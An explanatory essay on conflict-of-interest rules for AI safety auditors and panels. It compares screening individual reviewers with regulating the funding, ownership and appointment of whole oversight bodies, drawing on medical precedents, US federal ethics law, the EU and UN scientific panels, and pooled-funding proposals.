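# Conflict-of-interest rules for AI safety oversight bodies: screening individual reviewers or regulating the whole organisation

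## What the two kinds of rule are and what each one misses

Conflict-of-interest rules for AI safety oversight limit the ties between the people who check AI systems and the companies that build them. An oversight body is any board, panel, agency, auditor or evaluator that does this checking. Its reviewers are the individuals who take part in its judgments, and the auditee is the company under review. A reviewer-level rule applies to one person at a time. For example, someone who owns shares in the auditee, or who worked there last year, must declare it or step aside. An institution-level rule applies to the body itself and covers who pays it, owns it, appoints its members and can end its work.

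The choice between the two kinds of rule now matters in practice because AI companies are hiring their own auditors, and even an honest, skilled auditor can have a reason to please the company that hired it. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator and an independent committee of each company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

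### A conflict is a risk, not a proven bias

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because doctors and researchers often take money from the companies whose products they judge. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) defines a conflict of interest in its second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for an AI safety reviewer it would be an accurate finding about the system. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. Rules concentrate on money because outsiders can count it, not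 because it corrupts people more than the other interests do.

A conflict exists whether or not it affects anyone's judgment, so nobody can dismiss it by saying "I would never let it influence me." The committee declined to look into motives because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It also rejected the argument that people should judge the decision and ignore the interests behind it. Most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The argument looks even weaker in AI safety, where much of the evidence is legitimately secret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

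Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee measured by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. Harm is more serious when the decision affects more people and the person who makes it is accountable to nobody. A few shares create a mild conflict for a junior tester who runs a standard test, but a more serious one for the manager who decides what to test and what to publish.

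An institution can also have a conflict of interest. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, this happens when its own financial interests or those of its senior officials put its main decisions at risk of undue influence. The standard example is a university that owns part of a drug company and runs that company's trials. The Institute's committee noted that such conflicts had received less attention than personal ones. The 1995 US Public Health Service regulations deliberately left them out, and in a later survey of academic medical centres, only 38% of respondents had a policy on the institution's own financial interests.

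This is partly because the managers who would have to question a profitable relationship often benefit from it, if only in reputation. The money may also go to good causes, which makes the relationship easy to excuse. But the committee found no systematic research on institutional conflicts or the effects of policies against them, so its 2009 case for institution-level rules rested on reasoning and a few notorious scandals.

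### Who checks AI safety

The bodies that might need such rules differ in who pays them and who picks their members. Company board committees and ethics boards belong to the developer or have a contract with it. Hired evaluators and auditors test models or examine safety practices from outside. The leading developers currently choose and pay for these evaluations themselves (the auditee-pays model), according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government would license or designate to assess AI systems or developers.

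Government institutes are publicly funded. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of them, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Expert panels draw reviewers from several employers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, set up a confidential panel with members from universities, government institutes and outside evaluators.

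*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) sorts auditors by their relationship to the auditee: public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the auditee, and internal teams. It rates auditee-selected auditors as prone to leniency because they want to be selected again. It adds that many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts, for instance because they do consulting work at the same time.

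### The tools at each level

The lightest rule for individual reviewers is disclosure, where the reviewer reports an interest but continues with the review, and others can discount the judgment if they wish. Recusal goes further by requiring the reviewer to withdraw from the matter. Proposals differ on what should trigger it. Kalkar and colleagues would recuse anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding such equity and let the rest of the team disclose theirs, since many experts in the field own shares and a total ban could leave too few qualified people. The NeurIPS proposal lists more triggers, including co-authorship within the past five years, funding from the submitting organisation within the past 24 months, and shareholdings beyond what an ordinary index fund would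 contain.

Selling the shares removes the financial interest, whereas recusal only keeps the reviewer away from work that could affect it. But former employees of a private company may be unable to sell at short notice. A cooling-off period is a fixed time that must pass between working for an auditee and reviewing it, or the reverse. It addresses old loyalties and the hope of a future job, which a record of shareholdings would not reveal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, where a long wait would exclude too many people, recent company employees could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's lead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside a developer, also discusses rotating them, which reduces continuity and requires time to learn each developer's systems.

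A waiver does the opposite and lets a conflicted reviewer take part because the body needs that person. The Institute of Medicine committee accepted such exceptions. For example, a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery might help design an early trial if nobody else could ensure that the discovery is used safely.

Rules for the whole organisation start with its income. A body can refuse money from some sources. METR, an evaluator of advanced AI models funded by donations, does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. A body can also limit how much it takes from particular sources or groups of sources. The Society for General Internal Medicine, a US doctors' association, limited outside money to 33% of its operating budget, with no more than 10% from all health-care companies together and 5% from any one of them. A body's fee dependence is the share of its income that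 comes from one auditee. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions commonly treat 10% or 15% as the level at which fee dependence threatens independence, but they doubt that those figures suit a field with so few big clients.

Ownership rules stop an auditee and its checker from holding stakes in each other. Appointment and dismissal need separate rules, because a company that cannot choose a reviewer may still be able to remove one. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has a version of that protection, since separate trustees must agree before a member's contract ends. But Kalkar and colleagues observe that Meta still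 decides whether to refill the trust that funds the board. The board's budget is therefore less protected than its members' jobs.

Payment terms matter as well as amounts. A contract can forbid any fee that depends on the result, but an evaluator may still suspect that a harsh report will cost it the next contract. Pooled funding is meant to remove that worry by having several companies pay into one fund and a third party choose and pay the evaluator. A rule can also stop the body from selling other services to the companies it checks. Kalkar and colleagues want to ban advice and repair work, just as US law bans financial auditors from providing certain extra services.

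### When one person's conflict becomes everyone's

Imputation links the two levels by treating one person's conflict as a conflict of the whole organisation. Without it, an evaluator whose employee owns shares in the auditee gives the job to another employee. Under full imputation, the evaluator cannot take the job until the employee sells the shares or leaves.

The Institute of Medicine definition imputes some individual interests to the institution by counting those of senior officials as its own. The committee's example is a dean with a large holding in a medical device company, who could favour that company when deciding on appointments, promotions or laboratory space. Keeping the dean out of reviews of the company's products would not prevent this. A junior researcher with the same shares would not have that influence. That is a reason to impute leaders' interests but not most other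 people's, especially in a field where shareholdings are common and imputing everyone's could disqualify whole firms.

An organisation's conflict can also disqualify its staff. Under the NeurIPS proposal, researchers from an outside evaluator could join the panel only if no single frontier developer supplied most of that evaluator's funding. A researcher with no shares, family ties or company grants would still be ineligible if their employer failed this test.

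### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 20 staff and earns 60% of its income from company X, and one employee owns X shares. When X asks for a safety review, that employee discloses the shares and steps aside, and the evaluator assigns the work to others. The evaluator has followed its rule for individual reviewers, but the other 19 employees still get most of their pay from X. If the income supports all posts equally, X's money covers 12 of the 20 jobs, and the staff can easily work this out.

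Imputation would block the review only until the employee sold the shares. The evaluator could then go ahead, with its fee dependence still at 60%.

A cap on fee dependence does address the problem, but complying could require a large change in the evaluator's income. If the evaluator earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from X, it would need a total income of $40 million to keep that $6 million within a 15% cap. Its other clients would have to pay $34 million instead of the $4 million they pay now. If they paid no more than they do now, X's fee would have to fall to about $700,000. The cap doesn't cover the shares, so an evaluator that earned 14% of its income from X could put the shareholder in charge of the review without breaking any funding rule.

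The opposite case is a government institute whose chair owns shares in X. The institute runs entirely on public money, no company owns any of it, a minister appoints its members, and it sells nothing, so it passes every funding rule. Only a rule about the chair's own interests would cover this conflict. Selling the shares would end it, but recusal may be too weak a remedy, because a chair who sits out the vote on X can still decide who examines X and with what budget.

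| Rule | Evaluator with 60% of income from X and one employee who owns X shares | Public institute whose chair owns X shares |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Removes the employee; the fee dependence stays | Removes the chair's vote; power over staff and budget stays |
| Sale of shares | Ends the employee's conflict; the fee dependence stays | Ends the conflict |
| Imputation | Blocks the review until the employee sells or leaves; the fee dependence stays | Blocks the review until the chair sells or leaves |
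| Cap on fee dependence | Limits X's share of income; the employee's shares stay | No effect |
| Pooled funding | Ends direct payment by X; the employee's shares stay | No effect |

Unless the shareholding is very large, the 60% is probably the more severe of the evaluator's two conflicts under the Institute of Medicine's test, because it lasts as long as the contract and affects every reviewer. The public institute's only conflict is the chair's shares.

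Some ties would break none of the rules in the table. An evaluator may need the cooperation of the company it audits more than its money, since it cannot study an unreleased model without access. METR has received access and usage credits from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors in general may come to believe that continued access depends on favourable findings.

### Three positions and what divides them

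One position is to screen reviewers without regulating the body's finances, because individuals make the judgments, and their shares and past jobs are fairly easy to list. Another is to regulate the body, because whoever controls its income and appointments can influence every reviewer at once. The third is to do both, which Brundage and colleagues, Kalkar and colleagues and the NeurIPS proposal all favour.

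The choice depends largely on three questions of fact. Does screening individuals make their judgments less biased? Do reviewers report different things when someone other than the auditee pays and appoints them? And what are the drawbacks of strict rules, including lost expertise, expense and the chance that public funding replaces pressure from companies with pressure from politicians? If screening doesn't reduce bias but changing who pays and appoints reviewers does change what they report, there is little reason to lose scarce experts to recusals. If both kinds of rule work, the case for combining them depends on how serious the drawbacks are.

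## The case for screening individual reviewers

The argument for screening reviewers and leaving the body's finances alone is that individual people produce every finding. They choose the tests, decide whether a bad result matters and write what the public will read. A company that wants a lenient finding has to influence at least one of them. If none of them stands to gain, the company has no obvious way to use its money to influence the report.

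Personal interests are also fairly easy to list and check. A shareholding has a value and a job has dates, so a reviewer who leaves one off a disclosure form has made a provably false statement. It is much harder to prove that an evaluation organisation softened a report to avoid losing its biggest client.

Removing one reviewer does little damage to the body. If one member of a 60-person panel steps aside, the rest can carry on, whereas an organisation that would exceed a cap on fee dependence may have to turn down the whole evaluation. Recusal can also be partial, which helps when experts are scarce. An expert with shares in one company can sit out the review of that company and still work on others.

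Recusal works best when matters are separate, so that last advantage is smaller for the most advanced models, which only a few competing companies build. A harsh finding about company Y could raise the value of company X, so a reviewer who owns shares in X may have a stake in Y's review too. That reviewer may also have a stake in advice on a rule that covers every developer.

The case for screening individual reviewers is most convincing for bodies that are not paid by the companies they audit, such as expert panels set up by governments or the UN. A company can probably influence these bodies most easily through their members' own ties.

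### The procedure in US law

US law on federal employees and advisers shows what a full screening procedure looks like. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it an offence for executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Taking part includes giving advice and investigating. The section would apply to a federal employee who tests AI models. It also covers outside experts who join a federal advisory committee as "special Government employees". The government retains these employees for at most 130 days in any 365, according to *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, the Federal Labor Relations Authority's reprint of the law.

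The committee member first files a financial disclosure report. Besides the member's own holdings, Section 208 counts the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, and any organisation with which the member is discussing a future job. An expert who is negotiating for a post at X therefore can't advise on X, and a professor who owns no shares has a conflict if the university has a financial interest in the matter. This is imputation in reverse, from the organisation to the person, and it lets a rule for individual reviewers take account of some of the money that goes to institutions. This matters because part-time advisers often keep their outside jobs.

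The next step is to assess the adviser's interests. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, can exempt whole classes of interests as too remote or too small to matter. The official who appoints the adviser has to consider how any other interest relates to the issue at hand.

If the interest counts, the adviser has to stay out of the matter or get rid of the interest. Section 208 doesn't mention selling shares, but the ban no longer applies once the adviser has sold them. That option doesn't help the professor, who can't sell the university's investments.

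The appointing official can also grant two main kinds of waiver. The first is open to any employee whose interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The second is only for advisory committee members. The official must certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict, so even an adviser with a substantial interest can be admitted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers*, agencies may consider how sensitive the matter is and whether changing the person's duties would satisfy a reasonable observer. The waiver has to be granted early because, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Waivers Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 208(b)(3) for Members of Advisory Committees* (1992), even reading papers before a meeting might count as taking part.

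The weak point is that the official who certifies that the committee needs an expert is also responsible for appointing that expert, and so has a reason to conclude that the need is great.

Finally, an agency must release a waiver to anyone who asks, although it can withhold information that freedom-of-information law exempts. A 1989 amendment had set a stronger rule, under which agencies had to send their waivers to the director of the Office of Government Ethics, who had to make them all public. Congress replaced this with release on request in 1990, so an outsider now has to suspect that a waiver exists before asking for it.

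Section 208 covers only financial interests. Someone who left a company last month, sold all their shares in it and still feels loyal to old colleagues could review that company without violating Section 208. Having a complete procedure also does not show that reviewers make better judgments. Researchers have tested whether they do by studying disclosure and how committee members vote.

### The EU's scientific panel

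The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). By November the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A member with a large holding in either company would have had an obvious conflict of interest.

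Article 68 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires members to be impartial and take no instructions from anyone. Each member must draw up a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also bans members, during their two-year term, from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The qualification about independence is probably necessary, since anyone who subscribes to a chatbot has a contract with an AI provider.

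The Commission handles other interests case by case. Candidates had to complete a declaration form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). For the past five years, they had to list:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field;
- seats on those organisations' decision-making or scientific advisory bodies;
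- research support from such organisations, whether it went to the candidate or to the candidate's research institution;
- expert testimony for them, and posts in which the candidate represented interests or defended an opinion in the field.

Candidates also had to declare relevant patents, the interests of close family members, and current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 in any one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes. Because the limit applied to each company separately, a candidate with €9,000 in each of four AI developers could hold €36,000 in shares without listing any under shareholdings. Candidates could disclose such holdings in response to a final question about anything else that might undermine their independence, but they had to recognise them as relevant. Candidates who had sold their shares the week before didn't have to list them under shareholdings either.

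The Commission rejects incomplete forms and also looks at public information, such as candidates' publications. Under its guidance, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or restrict it, for example by keeping the member out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission has no equivalent of the American waiver for an adviser whom the body badly needs.

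Screening continues after appointment. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the European Commission considers possible conflicts again when it assigns tasks. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations in a single document, so outsiders can check its decisions without requesting documents.

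The ban can miss people whose employers work for AI companies. For example, someone on the staff of the hypothetical evaluator that earned 60% of its income from company X could have no personal contract with X, so the ban would not apply to them. The form would show their employer, and also X's payments if those counted as research support. The Commission would then decide whether that person could work on X.

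### The UN's scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and don't enforce rules against companies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve.

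Of the five steps, the resolution goes only as far as declaration. It doesn't say who should assess the disclosures, when a member should step aside or whether the public may see the forms. It also doesn't ban employees of AI companies. These gaps mattered as soon as the General Assembly appointed the members. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, but the resolution named nobody to look into it.

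The omissions were partly political. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The AI panel's chairs and vice-chairs have to write the panel's conflict-of-interest rules, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) a meeting of all member states decides them.

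The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. The EU's ban would have excluded at least the employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By mid-2026 the public could see the panel members' names, short biographies and a preliminary report. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that this was too little to show that the panel was independent. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also didn't separate money from help in kind or include any declarations of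 members' interests.

Tucker and colleagues said that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they objected that readers had no way to check. They noted that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. They wanted the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

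The request for declarations seems hard to refuse, because candidates already had to disclose their conflicts to be nominated. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one, so his declaration of interests is already public in the EU. Recusal would be more difficult. A Google employee can withdraw from a decision about Google, but most chapters of a report on AI as a whole affect Google. For such a report, limits on who can join and a balance of interests among each chapter's authors may be more useful.

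### Managing conflicts or excluding everyone who has one

Both the American and the EU procedures accept that some conflicted experts will take part and try to limit the damage. A stricter version of individual screening would exclude them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, argued for this in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), while the Commission was preparing the EU panel. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "Conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

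Its case was partly legal. The panel would help decide which models pose systemic risks and might examine companies' documents. If the panel wasn't objectively impartial, the companies could challenge the resulting decisions in court and win, as ICCL said had happened in a pharmaceutical case in March 2024. The Commission could therefore have a decision overturned because of one badly chosen expert, even if the decision was right on the merits.

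ICCL also thought it would be impossible for officials to manage conflicts one at a time, since AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks. It expected no shortage of suitable people, because the Commission and the member states already fund leading academics. If there was a shortage, the conflicted experts could join the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry members anyway.

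About six weeks later, ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) turned this into a specific amendment, under which any declared conflict would make a candidate ineligible. The Commission's draft was already close to that. It said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in an AI provider and made the absence of conflicts a selection criterion. The final regulation dropped both provisions. It bans jobs and contracts with providers, but a candidate who owns shares in one can still be eligible.

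It isn't clear whether ICCL would also exclude people because of who funds their employer. Industry money in universities is one of its main reasons for wanting exclusion, but neither document says that a company grant to a candidate's university would disqualify the candidate. A ban on personal shares and consultancies affects the people who have them, many of whom could sell or resign, but a ban based on grants to the employer could exclude a whole department, including people who received none of the money and can't give it back.

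The main objection to excluding reviewers with industry ties is that it would remove too many of the most knowledgeable people. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best AI experts often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for dangerous behaviour. Zenner considers these ties acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

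A balanced panel offers limited protection because the whole panel doesn't write every opinion. The regulation lets the Commission give a task to one lead author and two contributors. If two of those three have ties to the company concerned, the lack of ties among most of the other 57 members does little to offset this. The Commission would have to check for conflicts each time it assigned a task, which is the case-by-case management that ICCL distrusts.

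Zenner reports hundreds of applications for the 60 EU seats, and the UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. These numbers seem to support ICCL, but nobody has published how many of the applicants were both well qualified and free of ties. The EU also had to fill at least four-fifths of its seats with nationals of EU and associated countries and aim for at least one from each, which leaves less choice in small countries. To show how far industry influence has spread, ICCL's own letter quotes a US competition official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that is true of AI, a panel made up only of neutral experts will be hard to fill.

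An oversight body can exclude experts with conflicts of interest and still use their knowledge. The EU panel can hold hearings to gather evidence from outsiders, and an expert with industry ties could testify there without taking part in the panel's conclusions. This would work well for gathering facts about how companies test their models, but less well for hands-on evaluation, because the person who designs the test shapes the result.

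Exclusion therefore seems most reasonable for ties that are strong and easy to end, such as a current job or a large shareholding. The EU rules partly follow this approach, banning the jobs but deciding about the shares case by case. Employer funding is harder for either version to deal with. The Commission can keep a researcher away from matters that affect a company that funds their university, but the replacement may come from another university that the same company funds.

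## The case for regulating the whole body

When an organisation chooses and pays its own auditor, and can dismiss it, replacing one reviewer with a colleague achieves very little because the colleague depends on the same client. Supporters of institution-level rules argue that this shared interest matters more than most personal ones, and that no rule about individuals can remove it.

### How the pressure reaches a report

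The pressure starts when the company chooses an evaluator, and it exists even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators apply slightly different standards, so that three would fail a certain model and two would pass it. The company can get a pass by hiring one of the two. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, and a search of the reviewers' shareholdings would find nothing. Over the years, the lenient evaluators win more contracts and grow, while the strict ones shrink or relax their standards. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's credit rating could go to another.

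Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who depend on repeat business may produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms with their customers. For the invented evaluator that earned $6 million a year from company X, a harsh report that raised the chance of losing X from 10% to 30% would cost an expected $1.2 million a year.

A penalty for leniency would have to outweigh that, and penalties tend to be late and small. The accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000, as Scholl notes. Damage to an auditor's reputation can be much worse, as when clients abandoned Arthur Andersen after its audits of the energy company Enron. But Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

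A company can put pressure even on an evaluator that takes none of its money, because it controls the evaluator's access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who has written a law on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This evidence is second-hand, and Bauer-Kahan didn't identify any finding that an evaluator had left out, but it suggests that evaluators feel the pressure.

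Evaluators also need access to people. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

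At the last step, publication, a contract that lets the company veto a report can silence an evaluator that has resisted every other pressure. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions for exploiting a model's weaknesses. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, suggests letting the company correct errors and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion and the reasons for any cuts.

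### The Gelsinger case

A death in a medical trial shows how an institution can carefully examine one person's conflict of interest and leave its own in place. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified virus into his liver. Diet and drugs generally controlled his mild form of an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The researchers were trying to find a safe dose and didn't expect the trial to benefit him.

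Steinbrook sets out the finances in *The Gelsinger Case*. James Wilson directed the university institute behind the trial and had co-founded Genovo, which had the right to market his discoveries. Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2%. By 1999 Genovo was paying the institute more than $4 million a year, a substantial part of its budget. Wilson was the trial's formal sponsor, and its two main funders were Genovo and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to *Legal liabilities in research*, Gelsinger's family later alleged in a lawsuit that the university was to receive its stake in Genovo in place of research funding. The parties settled, so no court decided whether that was true.

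In early 1995, members of the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions that affected Genovo, and worried that his several roles would create conflicts for the medical school when it allocated resources. The draft minutes of one meeting also record a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, which is missing from the final version. The committee then recommended that Wilson's shares carry no votes and that he not sit on Genovo's scientific advisory board.

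According to the university, Wilson also did not recruit patients, obtain their consent or treat them, although he helped to design the trial and analyse the results. A stricter rule could have removed him from the trial completely, but the institute would still have depended on Genovo's $4 million, and the university would still have owned part of the company.

One sentence in the patients' consent form disclosed that the university, Wilson and Genovo all had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but it gave no amounts.

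It is much harder to show that the university's stake contributed to the death. Two bodies outside the university had approved the trial: an NIH advisory committee, by 12 votes to 1 with four abstentions, and the US Food and Drug Administration. Wilson's personal interest was also far larger than the university's. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, he received shares worth about $13.5 million and the university received about $1.4 million.

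Jesse's father, Paul Gelsinger, wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the committee "basically ignored" both Wilson's interests and the university's, and that this blinded everyone to the dangers. The minutes make that seem unfair to Wilson, but the complaint is more reasonable about the university, whose own committee would have had to recommend that it give up shares or funding. In 2003 the university revised its conflict-of-interest policies for faculty members in clinical trials, which again dealt with individuals.

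### What the ethics-board rule leaves out

US trials on people usually need approval from a research ethics board, and the university's own board was one of two that approved this trial. A federal rule, now 45 CFR 46.107(d) and formerly 46.107(e), bars board members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information the board asks for. A member with Genovo shares would have had to withdraw. The rule covers only members' own interests, so the university's stake did not stop its board from reviewing the trial. The same regulation requires at least one member from outside the institution, but the other members can outvote that person.

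The rule also doesn't cover who owns a board or pays its fees. Some American ethics boards are commercial businesses that charge the companies whose trials they review. If one drug company supplied most of a board's income, every member could still truthfully declare that they had no shares in or contract with that company. A private AI evaluator with one dominant client is in much the same position.

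Other bodies have tried to fill the gap. The Institute of Medicine describes 2004 guidance from the US health department that suggests questions for ethics boards to ask about an institution's finances. In 2008 two associations of universities and medical colleges went further and proposed that institutions should not run human trials in which they have a financial stake unless there is a compelling reason. They also suggested ways to manage such a stake, including asking another institution's ethics board to review the trial.

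Organisation-wide rules are harder to apply than a disclosure form. A large university may keep its patents, investments and gifts in separate offices, so nobody knows all of its interests. That problem should be smaller for AI evaluators, which are mostly small organisations with few clients.

### Developers hiring their own referees

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) applies the institutional argument to plans for the government to license competing IVOs. Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that if developers choose and pay the IVOs, they will hire the most lenient ones. Competition would then lower the IVOs' standards instead of improving them, as supporters of the plans expect it to.

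Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. Weil answers that this would require an agency with enough expertise to question technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and that a government with such an agency would have much less need for IVOs. Weil somewhat overstates this, because an agency that rechecked one audit in ten would need far fewer people than one that did every audit itself, although they would need the same skills.

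The essay, published in July 2026, says California's IVO bill, SB 813, had failed, but the legislature passed a rewritten version and the governor signed it on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law. The version Weil criticised would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and Weil feared they would then do only what earned that protection. The enacted law doesn't include the protection. But it lets an auditee pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so Weil's main objection still applies.

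A well-known counterexample is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier of electrical and other products. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, yet people trust its mark. Weil gives two explanations. First, UL began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who wanted accurate tests because they lost money when buildings burned. Second, buyers today are usually the ones a product could hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers can believe.

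AI is different because much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent. Buyers can be harmed too, for example if a business's own AI agent deletes its data. Still, the UL example shows that a checker can stay reliable even when the companies it audits pay it, provided that someone with money at stake wants accurate results.

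### Which links the remedies cut

The proposed remedies act on different parts of the process, and none of them deals with all of it.

| Remedy | Choice of checker | Fear of losing future work | Control of access | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding alone | Company still chooses | Remains, because the company can choose someone else next time | Remains | Remains |
| Assignment by a third party | Cut | Cut, unless the company can leave the scheme | Remains unless the scheme or a law guarantees access | Depends on the scheme's rules |
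| Mandatory insurance | Company still chooses its insurer | Offset by the insurer's fear of paying claims | Weakened, because the insurer can refuse cover | Needs a separate duty to disclose |
| Government evaluators | Cut | Cut | Remains unless a law guarantees access | Passes to the government, unless an agreement with the company limits it |

**Pooled funding.** *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. The fund must choose them because, if companies paid into one account but each still named its own assessor, the assessor would have just as much reason to please the company.

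Under one proposal, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund. For the largest companies, which were spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what big American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. It would rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

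But the fund itself would depend on a few companies. If the six companies that signed the White House accord paid equal amounts, each would supply about 17% of the money, above the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as a warning sign. Basing contributions on spending would make the biggest company's share even larger. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money. A company that disliked the fund's assessors could not dismiss them, but it could threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy or enough money from other sources would deal with that threat. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments to contribute as well, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

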